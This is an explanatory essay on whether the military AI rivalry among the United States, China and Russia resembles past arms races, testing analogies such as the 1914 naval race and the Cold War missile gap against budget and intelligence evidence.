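# Historical analogies for the military AI competition among the United States, China and Russia

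## What is being compared, and how can a historical analogy be tested?

The United States, China and Russia are all building artificial intelligence into their armed forces while watching what the others do. Officials and scholars usually explain this rivalry by comparing it with an older one, most often the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union. Such a historical analogy is an inference that because two situations are alike in some respects, what happened in the earlier one will happen in the later one. The choice of analogy matters in practice because a government that sees a new nuclear race will want to get ahead or negotiate limits, while one that compares AI to electricity will worry more about training and reorganisation.

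Leaders in all three capitals talk about AI as a contest. In July 2025 the White House named its national AI plan *Winning the Race* and likened the task to winning the space race. A timetable that China's government published in July 2017 called for the country to catch up by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become a global leader by 2030, according to the Brookings Institution's *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence*. Russian President Vladimir Putin told a conference on 26 November 2026 that AI could become an even more powerful tool for creation and for harm, including in the military sphere, according to RT's *Путин* (2026).

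These examples are not equally strong. Only the American plan explicitly names a past race. The Chinese plan covers AI in general, and Putin was speaking about the technology's power. Chinese officials tend to use the Cold War comparison as a reproach. They routinely accuse Americans of a "Cold War mentality", according to the United States Institute of Peace analysis *The Perils of a Cold War Analogy for Today's U.S.-China Rivalry*.

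### Three unequal rivals

Military AI means AI that armed forces use for any purpose, from logistics and intelligence analysis to targeting and autonomous weapons. In late 2026 much of it is routine software that plans supplies or sorts satellite images. Decision-support systems, which gather and rank information or options for a human commander, are closer to the fighting. A well-known example is Maven, which belongs to the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025). Autonomous weapons, such as drones that can select and attack a target without further human orders, are the most contested kind. Some military AI is purpose-built, and some uses general models that private companies developed for civilian customers.

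The military AI competition has no single object to count, unlike earlier arms races over warheads or battleships. AI is a general-purpose technology, meaning that, like electricity, it keeps improving, finds uses across most of the economy and needs complementary changes in skills and organisation before it yields benefits. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of such comparisons, notes that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology.

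The United States has the most money in AI, and most of it is private. Al Majalla's *Why the race to AI dominance has echoes of the Cold War* (2026) puts private American investment in 2025 at nearly $300 billion and federal AI contracts in 2026 at a little over $7 billion. American firms lead in data centres and frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. American forces also have recent war experience from the 2026 war with Iran.

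China comes second, and its state plays a much larger role. In 2026 its government was reportedly preparing a five-year, $295 billion programme for AI and data centres, about as much as American private investors spent in a single year. From 2013 to 2024, by Al Majalla's figures, American companies spent $471 billion on AI and Chinese companies $119 billion. Chinese developers have had trouble getting the best chips, so they have concentrated on efficiency. They have also attracted users in Asia and Africa with cheap open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Under a policy called military-civil fusion, Beijing tries to join civilian and defence industry, research and talent, but China has not fought a major war since 1979, when it fought Vietnam.

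Russia is the opposite case, with little money but years of experience fighting in Ukraine, where both armies depend heavily on drones. Britain ranked third in the same spending comparison with $28 billion, so Russian companies must have spent less than that. According to Lenta.ru's *Путин назвал преимущество России при развитии ИИ* (2026), Putin said in November 2026 that Russia's advantage in AI was its lead in civilian nuclear technology, presumably because data centres need so much electricity.

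These sums show what each country could draw on rather than what its armed forces can use, so they do not measure military AI directly. The ranking can still be compared with the nuclear one, in which the United States and Russia each hold more than 5,000 warheads and China a little over 600, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). Anyone applying a Cold War lesson therefore has to decide which country corresponds to the Soviet Union.

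### How analogies steer decisions

A sceptic would say that such comparisons don't change what governments do, because leaders make up their minds first and look for a flattering precedent afterwards. The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong examined that doubt in *Analogies at War* (1992), using the American decisions to intervene in Vietnam in 1965. He drew on interviews with senior officials and newly declassified documents, and counted the analogies that officials used in private separately from those they used in public.

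On 21 July 1965 President Lyndon Johnson met his advisers to consider sending 100,000 troops to South Vietnam. George Ball, the under secretary of state, spoke against it, and three colleagues attacked his arguments. Then Henry Cabot Lodge, the ambassador in Saigon, said a third world war was more likely if the United States stayed out, and asked whether the others could not see the similarity to "our own indolence at Munich". At Munich in 1938 the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, had agreed to let Hitler annex part of Czechoslovakia.

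Khong writes the logic of Lodge's remark as a proportion:

AX : BX :: AY : BY

Here A is Munich, B is Vietnam, X is appeasement out of indolence, and Y is a world war. Lodge saw such appeasement in both cases, and a world war had followed Munich. From these three seemingly known terms, he inferred the fourth, that appeasement in Vietnam would also end in a world war. This inference assumes that whatever connected X to Y in 1938 would connect them again in 1965, and the formula does not test that assumption.

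Khong argues more broadly that analogies help people define a situation, judge the stakes, find a response, and assess each option's chance of success, morality and dangers. In 1965, officials who thought of Munich saw enormous stakes. Those who thought of Korea, where American troops had thrown back a communist invasion from the north, expected intervention to work. They also remembered that China had entered the Korean War when American forces pushed too far, which inclined them to raise the pressure gradually. Ball thought of Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces had defeated the French in 1954, and expected the Americans to fare no better. Khong argues that these three analogies together can account for Johnson's choices, including gradual escalation over harsher options.

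Lodge's outburst does not quite answer the sceptic, because Lodge was trying to persuade his colleagues. *Beware of Munich* (Khong, 2021) provides better evidence. While deliberating, Johnson wrote that giving in would be "another Munich" in a private note, where he had nobody to persuade. His old friend Senator Mike Mansfield repeatedly warned him that Vietnam was not another Munich, without effect.

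Leaders also use history as advocacy. Mumford (2015), in *Parallels, prescience and the past*, argues that this has become more common since the attacks of September 2001, and cites officials who likened Saddam Hussein to Hitler to justify invading Iraq. The motive matters little for testing an analogy, because a bad inference is no better when the speaker believes it.

Each generation also tends to overcorrect for the last one's mistake. British and French leaders of the 1930s thought that rigid diplomacy had caused the war of 1914, which encouraged them to conciliate Hitler. Their successors therefore rejected conciliation in Korea, in the Suez crisis of 1956 and in Vietnam. Analogies served leaders better in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which Khong treats as an exception. President John F. Kennedy worried about repeating 1914 and about the United States launching a surprise attack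 like Pearl Harbor, and he chose a naval blockade over an air strike.

Nearly all of this evidence is American, which leaves a real gap on China and Russia. There are scattered signs that Chinese leaders reason the same way. Deng Xiaoping reportedly equated the student protests of 1989 with the chaos of the Cultural Revolution before crushing them, and in January 2013 Xi Jinping asked an audience at the Central Party School why the Soviet Union had disintegrated. But no researcher has had the access to files in Beijing or Moscow that Khong had to the Johnson papers in Texas.

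### A test in four steps

The historian Ernest May complained in the 1970s that policymakers use the first analogy that comes to mind and never ask how it might mislead them. He and the political scientist Richard Neustadt later taught officials at Harvard a method for avoiding this mistake, which they published in *Thinking in Time* (1986). Under their method, before using a precedent, an official lists what is known about the present situation, what is unclear and what is presumed, and then lists the likenesses and differences between then and now. A summary of the method on NASA's history pages also includes asking what new evidence would change a presumption.

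A policy can be sound even if the comparison used to support it fails. Neustadt and May criticised President Harry Truman for drawing false analogies when North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, yet they supported his initial decision to send troops, The New York Review of Books reported. The lists test only the comparison, and the decision may have other reasons behind it.

But listing likenesses and differences doesn't show which ones matter. Any two episodes differ in countless ways, and the historian David Hackett Fischer called a perfect analogy a contradiction in terms. So a critic can always find a difference and a supporter can always find a likeness. The political scientist Robert Jervis observed that people pay more attention to what happened than to why it happened. This suggests that a difference counts against an analogy when it removes or weakens the cause of the old outcome,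 and can usually be ignored otherwise. Combining this with the work of Khong and of Neustadt and May gives a four-step test.

1. Name the outcome in the old case that the speaker expects to see again.
2. Name the mechanism, the chain of causes that produced that outcome.
3. Ask whether that mechanism is present now.
4. Check the resulting prediction against evidence.

The mechanism is the weak point of many popular analogies. People who cite Munich usually assume that a firmer Britain would have stopped Hitler in 1938 and prevented the Second World War. Khong points out that this is a guess about events that never happened.

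Comparisons with military AI often invoke the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to become safer make another less safe and prompt it to respond, even if neither wants a war. Jervis, who set out the theory in a 1978 article, argued that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Software is hard to classify as defensive or offensive, since a program that tracks incoming aircraft may look much like one that picks targets. The Brookings Institution already described an acute security dilemma between the United States and China during Donald Trump's first term, and warned that AI in weapons could push each side to keep its research national and secret.

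The test can be applied to a common inference from the Cold War, that Washington and Beijing can avoid fighting each other because Washington and Moscow did so through four decades of rivalry. That outcome is real but narrower than it sounds, because each superpower often fought the other's clients. USIP looks to the Cuban crisis for the mechanism. Soviet leaders were reluctant to risk an all-out war over Cuba, a distant ally, and both superpowers worked to cool the dispute afterwards.

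Today's nearest counterpart is Taiwan, another island close to one great power and backed by its rival. The mechanism looks weak there. Chinese leaders count unification with Taiwan as a core interest and have tied it to the Communist Party's legitimacy, so backing down would hurt them far more than it hurt Moscow in 1962. If the analogy held, tension over Taiwan should be easing, but the island remains the most contentious issue between Washington and Beijing, and Beijing has increased its pressure on it. The two countries have not fought, and in November 2026 Xi called their relations "generally stable and improved", according to the Associated Press. But the fact that the earlier peace lasted is no assurance that this one will.

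Mumford would object to the fourth step, on the view that history can offer only perspective and context, not predictions. This is a fair warning to historians. But a leader who says a country must win this race as it won an earlier one has already made a prediction, and it seems reasonable to check it.

Commentators compare the present rivalry with many historical cases, including the nuclear arms race and the race between Britain and Germany to build battleships before 1914. Some recall the "missile gap", the American fear in the late 1950s of having fallen behind in long-range missiles. Others propose a new Manhattan Project, after the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, or treaties and inspectors on the nuclear model. Economists draw on the spread of electricity, and people who worry about accidents cite the crises of 1914 and 1983. Other comparisons are with the way governments,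 firms and universities divided up Cold War research, the Soviet Union's position in the Cold War, and the spread of nuclear weapons to countries such as France, India and Israel. Most of them use the phrase "arms race", which means a military build-up that rivals drive in one another.

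## Is the military AI competition an arms race?

Journalists and officials call almost any hurried contest between countries an arms race, but researchers who study how wars begin need a definition they can check against budgets. Michael Wallace's *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979) provided one that has since been used in the debate about AI.

### Wallace's definition

Wallace defines an arms race as abnormally fast, simultaneous growth in the actual military spending of two or more states. The growth must come from the pressure of their rivalry, not from domestic causes. The states' foreign and defence policies must also depend heavily on each other, and their capabilities must be roughly comparable, so a great power that outspends a small neighbour is not in an arms race with it. Samuel Huntington (1987) likewise treated the direct link between two states' military preparations as the defining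 feature of an arms race.

Wallace put normal growth in military spending at 4 to 5% a year after inflation. In an arms race, by his account, it exceeds 10% and sometimes reaches 20 or 25%. Other scholars use a different threshold or give no number, so growth just above or below 10% is weak evidence of whether a race is under way.

Wallace found that serious disputes between major powers ended in war in 23 of 28 cases when an arms race had come first, and in 3 of 71 when none had. Critics objected to both his index of arms races and his choice of disputes. Sample (1997) retested the argument in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* using other scholars' measures. In one test, 14 of 53 disputes with an arms race ended in war (26%), compared with 17 of 204 without one (8%). So calling a competition an arms race does imply a higher risk of war, though the link is much weaker than Wallace thought.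 Part of the link may also exist because states that expect to fight buy weapons first.

### The naval race before 1914

The battleship race between Britain and Germany is a useful test of these thresholds. HMS Dreadnought, which Britain launched in 1906, made every older battleship obsolete, including Britain's own, which gave Germany a chance to catch up. In 1908 Germany raised its building rate from three large warships a year to four. Britain ordered two that year, then eight in 1909 after a public panic. Ministers defended the larger order with forecasts of how many ships Germany would soon have. By August 1914 Britain had 29 modern battleships and battlecruisers, and Germany had 17.

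The budgets moved in the same way. German naval spending rose from about £12 million in 1906 to about £20 million in 1909, or 19% a year. The British naval budget rose from £32.3 million in 1908 to £40.6 million in 1910, or 12% a year. Prices were fairly stable, so real growth was not much lower. Both countries passed Wallace's 10% threshold, Britain a year or two later, as one would expect if it was reacting to Germany. The race slackened from 1910 to 1913, when German naval spending grew by only about 3% a year as the government turned its attention to the army.

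Total military spending can hide an arms race, however. British army spending barely changed between 1908 and 1910, so Britain's army and navy budgets together grew by only about 7% a year. That was faster than usual but did not clearly indicate a race, even though Britain was in one of the most famous arms races in history. It therefore makes sense to test military AI twice, on total spending and on the weapons in question.

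### Richardson's equations

Wallace's thresholds identify fast growth but do not explain why it continues or stops. The English meteorologist and pacifist Lewis Fry Richardson had earlier tried to explain this with two equations:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two states' levels of armament, usually measured by spending, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those levels change. The term ky is the first state's reaction to its rival's arms, and a larger k means a more nervous state. The term −ax represents the cost of the arms it already has, which slows further arming. The constant g covers everything that would make it arm even if the rival had no weapons, such as an old grievance or an ambition, and a negative g represents goodwill. In the second equation, l, b and h correspond to k, a and g for the other state.

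The arming settles down if ab > kl. To see why, suppose the second state adds one unit of arms. The first state's resting level rises by k/a units. The second state answers that rise in turn, and its own level goes up by l/b for each unit. One full round of reactions therefore multiplies the original increase by kl/ab. When this number is below 1, each round is smaller than the one before, and the first state ends up at

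x = (kh + bg) / (ab − kl)

with a matching formula for the second. When the number is above 1, each round is larger, and nothing in the equations stops the build-up.

Suppose two identical states each spend $50 billion, with a = b = 0.5 and g = h = 20. If k = l = 0.3, then ab is 0.25 and kl is 0.09, so the case is stable. Each state adds 0.3 × 50 − 0.5 × 50 + 20 = $10 billion in the first year, and its spending eventually levels off at (6 + 10) / 0.16 = $100 billion. If k = l = 0.6, then kl is 0.36, more than ab, and spending grows without limit. The table shows both cases in yearly steps, which slightly simplifies the continuous equations.

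| Year | Stable case, k = l = 0.3 ($ billion) | Runaway case, k = l = 0.6 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 1 | 60.0 | 75.0 |
| 2 | 68.0 | 102.5 |
| 3 | 74.4 | 132.8 |
| 4 | 79.5 | 166.0 |

In the stable case, spending grows by 20% in the first year and 13% in the second. Both figures are above Wallace's threshold, even though the two states' spending eventually levels off. A year or two of very fast growth is therefore poor evidence of a spiral. The trend in the yearly increases is better evidence, since they shrink in the stable case (10, 8, 6.4) and grow in the runaway case (25, 27.5, 30.3).

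Richardson's equations fitted the budgets of the two European alliances from 1909 to 1913 well, but on only a handful of data points. Rattinger (1976), in *Econometrics and Arms Races*, reviewed later statistical work and concluded that it had so far mainly influenced efforts to estimate the coefficients. Even estimating the coefficients is out of reach for military AI, because it would take years of comparable spending figures from both sides. The equations are still useful for separating two causes of rising spending. An increase in American spending because China has armed belongs to k, while an increase because of a war in the Middle East belongs to g, and a large g alone does not make an arms race.

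### Scharre's spending test

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Paul Scharre (2021) applied Wallace's definition to military AI and concluded that there was no arms race. He accepted that the United States and China arguably had comparable capabilities and closely linked defence policies, but argued that spending did not fit the definition. Bloomberg Government had estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI-related research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of a budget of more than $700 billion. Even doubling that amount would have added less than one percentage point to the budget's growth.

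This argument was sound for total spending, but a budget share doesn't measure growth. Spending on a small item can grow abnormally fast for years before it noticeably changes the total. The estimate also covered only the United States. Scharre called it crude and limited his conclusion to spending at the time.

### The autonomy budget for 2027

In April 2026 the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an office that tests drones and the software that coordinates them. The group had received $225.9 million in 2026. This appeared to be the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). The whole defence request was $1.5 trillion, 42% more than the year before. At 3% inflation, for example, that would be real growth of about 38%, far above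 Wallace's threshold.

But most of the money depended on a bill that did not yet exist. Only $1 billion of the group's money was in the base budget, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*. The other $53.6 billion was to come through reconciliation, a procedure that lets a Senate majority pass a budget bill without votes from the other party. The Pentagon sought $350 billion of its total request this way. Jules Hurst, its acting comptroller, said it chose reconciliation partly for items that needed a one-time increase. A one-time increase fits poorly with the idea of an arms race, in which spending keeps climbing.

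Much of the $53.6 billion was not strictly for AI either. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) lists $16.9 billion for buying uncrewed systems, $14.4 billion for defences against them, $13.5 billion for supplying forces under attack, and $4.3 billion for institutional systems and staff. Only $4.5 billion, about 8%, was for "collaborative autonomy", which enables machines to work together. Some of the drones would also carry AI, so the AI share is higher, but nobody has published it. Oliverio treats the $53.6 billion as separate from the roughly $50 billion in reconciliation money that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sought in October, while Breaking Defense places it inside the reconciliation request. The two sums may well be the same money, so adding them together risks counting it twice.

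Congress had not passed the reconciliation bill by early December 2026, and its prospects had been poor for months. In June two senior Republican senators, Susan Collins and Mitch McConnell, doubted that the Senate would pass it. Freedberg (2026) reported in *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails* that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, replied that the department might sacrifice expensive traditional weapons to protect its drones. A new command for autonomous warfare was also waiting for its first funding from the bill, according to Myers (2026) in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command*.

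On 1 September Congress passed a stopgap spending bill that kept the Pentagon's budget at $838.5 billion a year until 11 December. Such bills usually prevent new programmes from starting, and this one did not renew the one-time money from 2025, according to *Congress Passes Short-Term Funding, Putting DOD's $1.5T Budget on Hold* (Hadley, 2026). In November Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said the $350 billion bill was "not going to happen", according to *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (Newsroom America, 2026). By then the Democrats had won the midterm elections and were preparing to take over the House in January, so Republicans had very little time to pass a bill on their own.

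The Senate's draft spending bill is a better guide to what Congress might fund. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* describes an additional $3 billion for the autonomy group within the ordinary budget. If Congress also keeps the $1 billion base request, the group would get about $4 billion, some 18 times its 2026 budget but only 7% of what the Pentagon wanted. On 3 December the full-year defence budget was still unsettled. Senate leaders were preparing to combine another stopgap with the annual defence policy bill, and the parties were discussing new money for munitions, according to *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026).

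The whole budget's growth rate depends on the starting point. The Senate draft, at about $1.07 trillion, is 28% above the $838.5 billion in the stopgap. American defence spending plans for 2026 also included one-time reconciliation money, however, and Bloomberg Government's 42% figure implies a 2026 total of about $1.06 trillion. Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee, expected the final 2027 figure to be closer to $1 trillion (Beinart 2026, *Coons*). Measured from the larger starting point, the budget would hardly grow, even before adjusting for inflation.

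The Pentagon also does not spend approved money at once. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* complains that the Pentagon had committed only half of its 2025 reconciliation money almost a year after Congress approved it. The committee also calls its bill the largest annual discretionary investment in defence in American history after inflation, but at 3.22% of GDP it is well below the Cold War average.

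The $54.6 billion request was 3.6% of the total request, about five times the 0.7% share that Scharre found for AI research. The $4 billion that the group might receive would be 0.4% of the Senate draft. Neither figure is directly comparable with Scharre's, because the group pays for much besides AI and other parts of the Pentagon have their own AI programmes.

### Chinese and Russian spending

An arms race requires at least two countries. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2026) publishes the figures usually used to compare military budgets. Its percentages are adjusted for inflation, and its figures for China and Russia are estimates.

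| | Spending in 2025 | Change in 2025 | Change, 2016–2025 | Share of GDP in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $954 billion | −7.5% | +11% | 3.1% |
| China | $336 billion | +7.4% | +62% | 1.7% |
| Russia | $190 billion | +5.9% | +96% | 7.5% |

None of the three countries increased its military spending by as much as 10% in 2025, and the United States, the largest spender, reduced its own. The US decline is partly due to SIPRI counting military aid as spending by the donor, since the United States approved no new military aid money for Ukraine that year. Nan Tian, who directs SIPRI's work on military expenditure, expects the decline to be short-lived because Congress approved more than $1 trillion for 2026, according to Asia Pacific Defence Reporter.

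China's military spending has risen for 31 years in a row, and the 2025 increase was its largest in a decade. Yet growth over the nine years averaged about 5.5% a year, only a little above Wallace's normal range. Spending has also stayed at about 1.7% of GDP, so it has roughly kept pace with the economy. Britain's naval budget followed a quite different pattern in 1909 and 1910.

Only Russia has shown clearly abnormal growth in military spending. *A Budget for a Fifth Year of War* (Cooper, 2026) reports that Russia's spending rose in real terms by 38% in 2024 and about 6% in 2025. According to SWP, a German foreign policy institute, spending in the first half of 2026 was 10.7 trillion roubles, 30% more than a year earlier, although the government had planned a cut. If the 30% is not adjusted for inflation, the real increase was smaller, but even with 10% inflation it would be about 18%.

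All these figures have serious limits. SIPRI estimates that about 79% of Russia's national defence budget was classified in 2025. Jamestown's *Military Spending Now Half of Russia's Budget* reports that German intelligence believes the war costs far more than Moscow admits. Converting at market exchange rates also understates what China and Russia can buy, because soldiers and engineers there earn less than Americans do. None of these totals separates out spending on AI, or even on drones, which is the worst gap for the AI question.

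### Rivalry, war and domestic politics

Wallace's definition also requires that competition between the rivals cause the growth. Russia does not meet this requirement. Its spending jumped because it invaded Ukraine, and it turned to cheap drones because it was fighting a long war of attrition and had lost many costlier aircraft and armoured vehicles. Russia is certainly competing with Ukraine in drones, but that is little evidence of a race with the United States or China.

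The American case is more mixed. China is one motive for the increase. The autonomy group took over Replicator, a programme from Joe Biden's presidency to acquire thousands of cheap drones, particularly for use in the Pacific, and the Senate committee names China first among the adversaries that justify its bill. But the committee also says that American operations in 2026 exposed how shallow the country's stocks of munitions are. Rogers said that any smaller reconciliation bill would have to cover the shortfall that Venezuela and Iran had left in the defence budget. A good part of the increase therefore falls under g, the term in Richardson's model for motives other than a rival's arms.

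Domestic politics explains much of the timing. The administration could ask for $350 billion through reconciliation because its party controlled both houses of Congress, and the plan faltered because some Republican senators doubted it and an election was coming. Domestic politics also shaped Britain's warship orders in 1909, so its influence does not by itself rule out an arms race. But British ministers argued over a forecast of German ships, while much of the American argument has been about which kind of bill should provide the money.

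China's military spending has grown steadily in line with GDP, which suggests a long programme more than a reaction to any particular American step. SIPRI connects the spending to the goal of modernising all of China's forces by 2035. Beijing may well be reacting to American AI by moving money within its budget, as Germany once moved money between its army and navy. The totals would not show such a shift, and there is no public spending series that would confirm it.

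### Whether AI can be the object of an arms race

Some critics think the question itself is mistaken because AI is not a weapon. The researcher Heather Roff wrote in 2019 that the arms race framing "misrepresents the competition going on among countries", and Scharre agrees. Because AI is a general-purpose technology, he expects its largest long-term benefits to come from civilian uses. James Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), adds that companies seeking profit do most of the competing. He also argues that there is no single thing to count in AI, and that there are so many statistics that people can select some to support any claim about who is ahead.

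Lewis also suspects the motives behind the phrase, which people often use to press for more spending. Scharre worries that talk of a race will tempt armed forces to skip tests. His example is the V-22 Osprey, an American tiltrotor aircraft. Its managers were under schedule pressure and carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect. That effect later caused a crash that killed 19 people in April 2000. No rival was close to fielding such an aircraft. If budget deadlines alone could lead managers to skip these tests, fear of a competitor could plausibly lead them to take greater risks.

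These are good reasons not to call the whole AI competition an arms race, but they do not rule out a race in particular weapons that use AI. Steel and steam turbines were not weapons either, and British and German firms competed to sell industrial goods worldwide, but Britain and Germany still raced to build one kind of ship. Autonomous drones could be the object of a similar race now. They are weapons, governments pay for them, and anyone with access to the factories could count them. Hegseth has spoken of hundreds of thousands of one-way attack drones in the near term and millions in later years. Lewis's point about counting is much stronger for software that ranks targets or plans supplies.

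On this narrower question, the American evidence is one enormous budget request, which Congress has mostly not met, and a much smaller increase in a Senate draft. Even the smaller increase would be abnormally fast growth for the office concerned. But evidence of a race would have to show spending on autonomous weapons growing by more than 10% a year for several years in both the United States and China, with each government responding to the other's purchases. The American spending record has barely begun, and China does not publish its spending on these weapons.

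## How well did Cold War rivals know who was ahead, and do today's know better?

American officials in the 1950s also had to judge a rival that published little about its weapons. Foreigners saw most new Soviet aircraft only at parades and air shows, where the Kremlin controlled what they saw. Twice that decade, US intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would soon overtake the United States in weapons that could reach American cities, and both times they were badly wrong.

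### The bomber gap

The "bomber gap" began at a Moscow air display in 1955. Soviet pilots apparently flew the same ten Bison heavy bombers past the reviewing stand in different formations, so Western observers thought they saw at least 20. Analysts allowed for aircraft under repair and concluded there might be as many as 40. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, this deception led to a series of overestimates of Soviet bomber production.

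In 1956 the agencies expected the Soviet Union to have about 90 Bisons and 130 Bears, another heavy bomber, by mid-1957, and about 800 heavy bombers by mid-1960. In May 1957, in *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength*, CIA estimators put the actual numbers at 35 to 45 Bisons and 30 to 40 Bears, about a third of the forecast. They also doubted the forecast of 800. According to Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, the Soviet Union never fielded more than 150 heavy bombers, plus about 50 that served as tankers.

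The inflated projections came from the Air Force, which wanted more B-52 bombers. Advocates of air power had been warning of a bomber gap since 1948, according to Arms Control Wonk (2012), so the argument predated the Bison. In July 1956 U-2 spy planes photographed nine long-range bomber bases and found no Bisons, which helped the White House refuse the extra B-52s. The forecast for 1959 fell from 250–450 aircraft to 100–150 in one year, according to *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*.

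### The missile gap

By then Americans were worrying about the intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States from Soviet territory and which no defence could stop. Until March 1957 US agencies expected the first Soviet ICBMs to enter service in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. After the Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October, analysts brought their estimate forward to 1958 or 1959 and forecast a huge build-up. The table combines figures from Garthoff, the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970) and the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

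| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM launchers in 1961 |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | up to 500 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 |
| Later count | 4 |

Analysts could monitor test launches, but they had almost no evidence of how many missiles Soviet factories made or where troops deployed them. They decided that this did not prove a lack of missiles. In a draft briefing from February 1961, Sherman Kent, who ran the office that wrote the estimates, admitted that the agencies would have preferred to give no numbers. The agencies gave numbers anyway because the ICBM was too important to leave out.

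Until January 1960, estimates of Soviet missiles also showed how many the Soviet Union could build, not how many it probably would, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. Politicians and journalists compared these estimates with the number of missiles the United States actually planned, which made the gap look wider.

Analysts could draw opposite conclusions even from good evidence. When Soviet ICBM tests paused in 1958 and 1959, Air Force analysts thought the missile worked and deployment had begun. The CIA, the Army and the Navy correctly suspected technical trouble. The first Soviet ICBM was too cumbersome to deploy widely, and Moscow had decided to wait for a better one.

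Satellite photographs settled most of the argument in 1961. Analysts could recognise launch sites in the field because the sites closely resembled installations at the Soviet test range. The Air Force still insisted that the Soviet Union had about 50 launchers. The United States had put its first ICBM into service in September 1959, and it never had fewer ICBMs than the Soviet Union during the supposed gap.

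The error helped the Air Force argue for money and gave Democrats a way to attack President Dwight Eisenhower. John F. Kennedy said in October 1960 that the Soviets would be ahead in missiles in the early 1960s. Official estimates gave him some grounds for this, but he preferred the Air Force's higher numbers to what the administration told him. In *Of myths and missiles*, Day rejects the common story that officials kept Kennedy uninformed until he took office. The error also helped the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who boasted that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages" and told his son that the important thing was for Americans to believe in Soviet power.

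In December 1960, Air Force intelligence warned that within 24 months Moscow might use its advantage to make the United States choose between war and backing down. The Cuban missile crisis came within that time, but it arose from Soviet weakness in missiles, as Garthoff points out, and Moscow backed down.

Meanwhile the same agencies underestimated the Soviet missiles aimed at Europe. In 1960 they thought Moscow needed about 250 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, but it eventually built 709. Garthoff attributes this error to mirror-imaging, the habit of assuming that a rival shares one's own priorities. American analysts cared most about weapons that could reach America, and they assumed Soviet planners did too.

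### Sputnik, the Moon race and the finish line

Sputnik shocked the American public but not the government. US intelligence had expected a Soviet satellite by the end of 1957, according to Ryan and Keeley's *Sputnik and US Intelligence*. Eisenhower remarked that the Soviets had merely put "one small ball in the air", and his popularity fell sharply.

Sputnik mattered because the whole world could see which country had launched a satellite first, even though the satellite itself did no harm. The Moon race was a similar contest for prestige, with an even clearer end. In 1961 Kennedy set the goal of landing a man on the Moon and bringing him home before the decade was out, and American astronauts did it in July 1969, so nobody had to estimate who had won.

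The White House compared its 2025 AI plan to that race. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) object that military AI has no such endpoint, because each side keeps adding capabilities and copying the other's. To win for good, they argue, a country would have to conquer its rival, destroy its ability to do AI research or frighten it into permanent submission. They want officials to say so openly if that is the aim.

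People who talk of winning the AI race define winning differently. Many in the Biden administration thought that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks, would gain lasting dominance. An AI that could improve itself might extend its lead faster than anyone could follow. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent this, though their forecast concerns a technology with no close precedent. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser in Trump's second term, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology, in other words, by market share. A military definition would have to be something like the ability to stop an invasion of Taiwan, which depends on ships and missiles as well as AI.

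Commentators also use "Sputnik moment" for any foreign achievement in AI that shocks a country into action. The investor Kai-Fu Lee used it to describe the effect on China when AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat the Go champions Lee Sedol in 2016 and Ke Jie in 2017. The Chinese government published its national AI plan two months after Ke's defeat, though officials had presumably started work on it earlier. In January 2025 the American investor Marc Andreessen used the phrase for R1, a model that works through problems step by step, made by the Chinese company DeepSeek.

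The DeepSeek comparison is the weaker of the two, because Sputnik was the first artificial satellite, whereas the American company OpenAI had released a model of the same kind as R1 four months earlier. Sacks nevertheless cited R1 as proof that President Trump was right to cancel Biden's executive order on AI, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. After the original Sputnik shock, American missile forecasts went from fairly accurate to wildly wrong.

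### What Chinese experts think

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led Project Maven in its early years, has warned of a similar error over AI. In *Written Testimony of Lieutenant General John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan* (2023), he told senators that exaggerated claims and ignorance of other countries' progress were feeding "a dangerous cycle of mutual suspicion". He said that American and Chinese leaders were each convinced the other side was advancing rapidly, and that they might rush untested systems into service. He rejected the idea that the United States had lost the race, but said it must not slow down.

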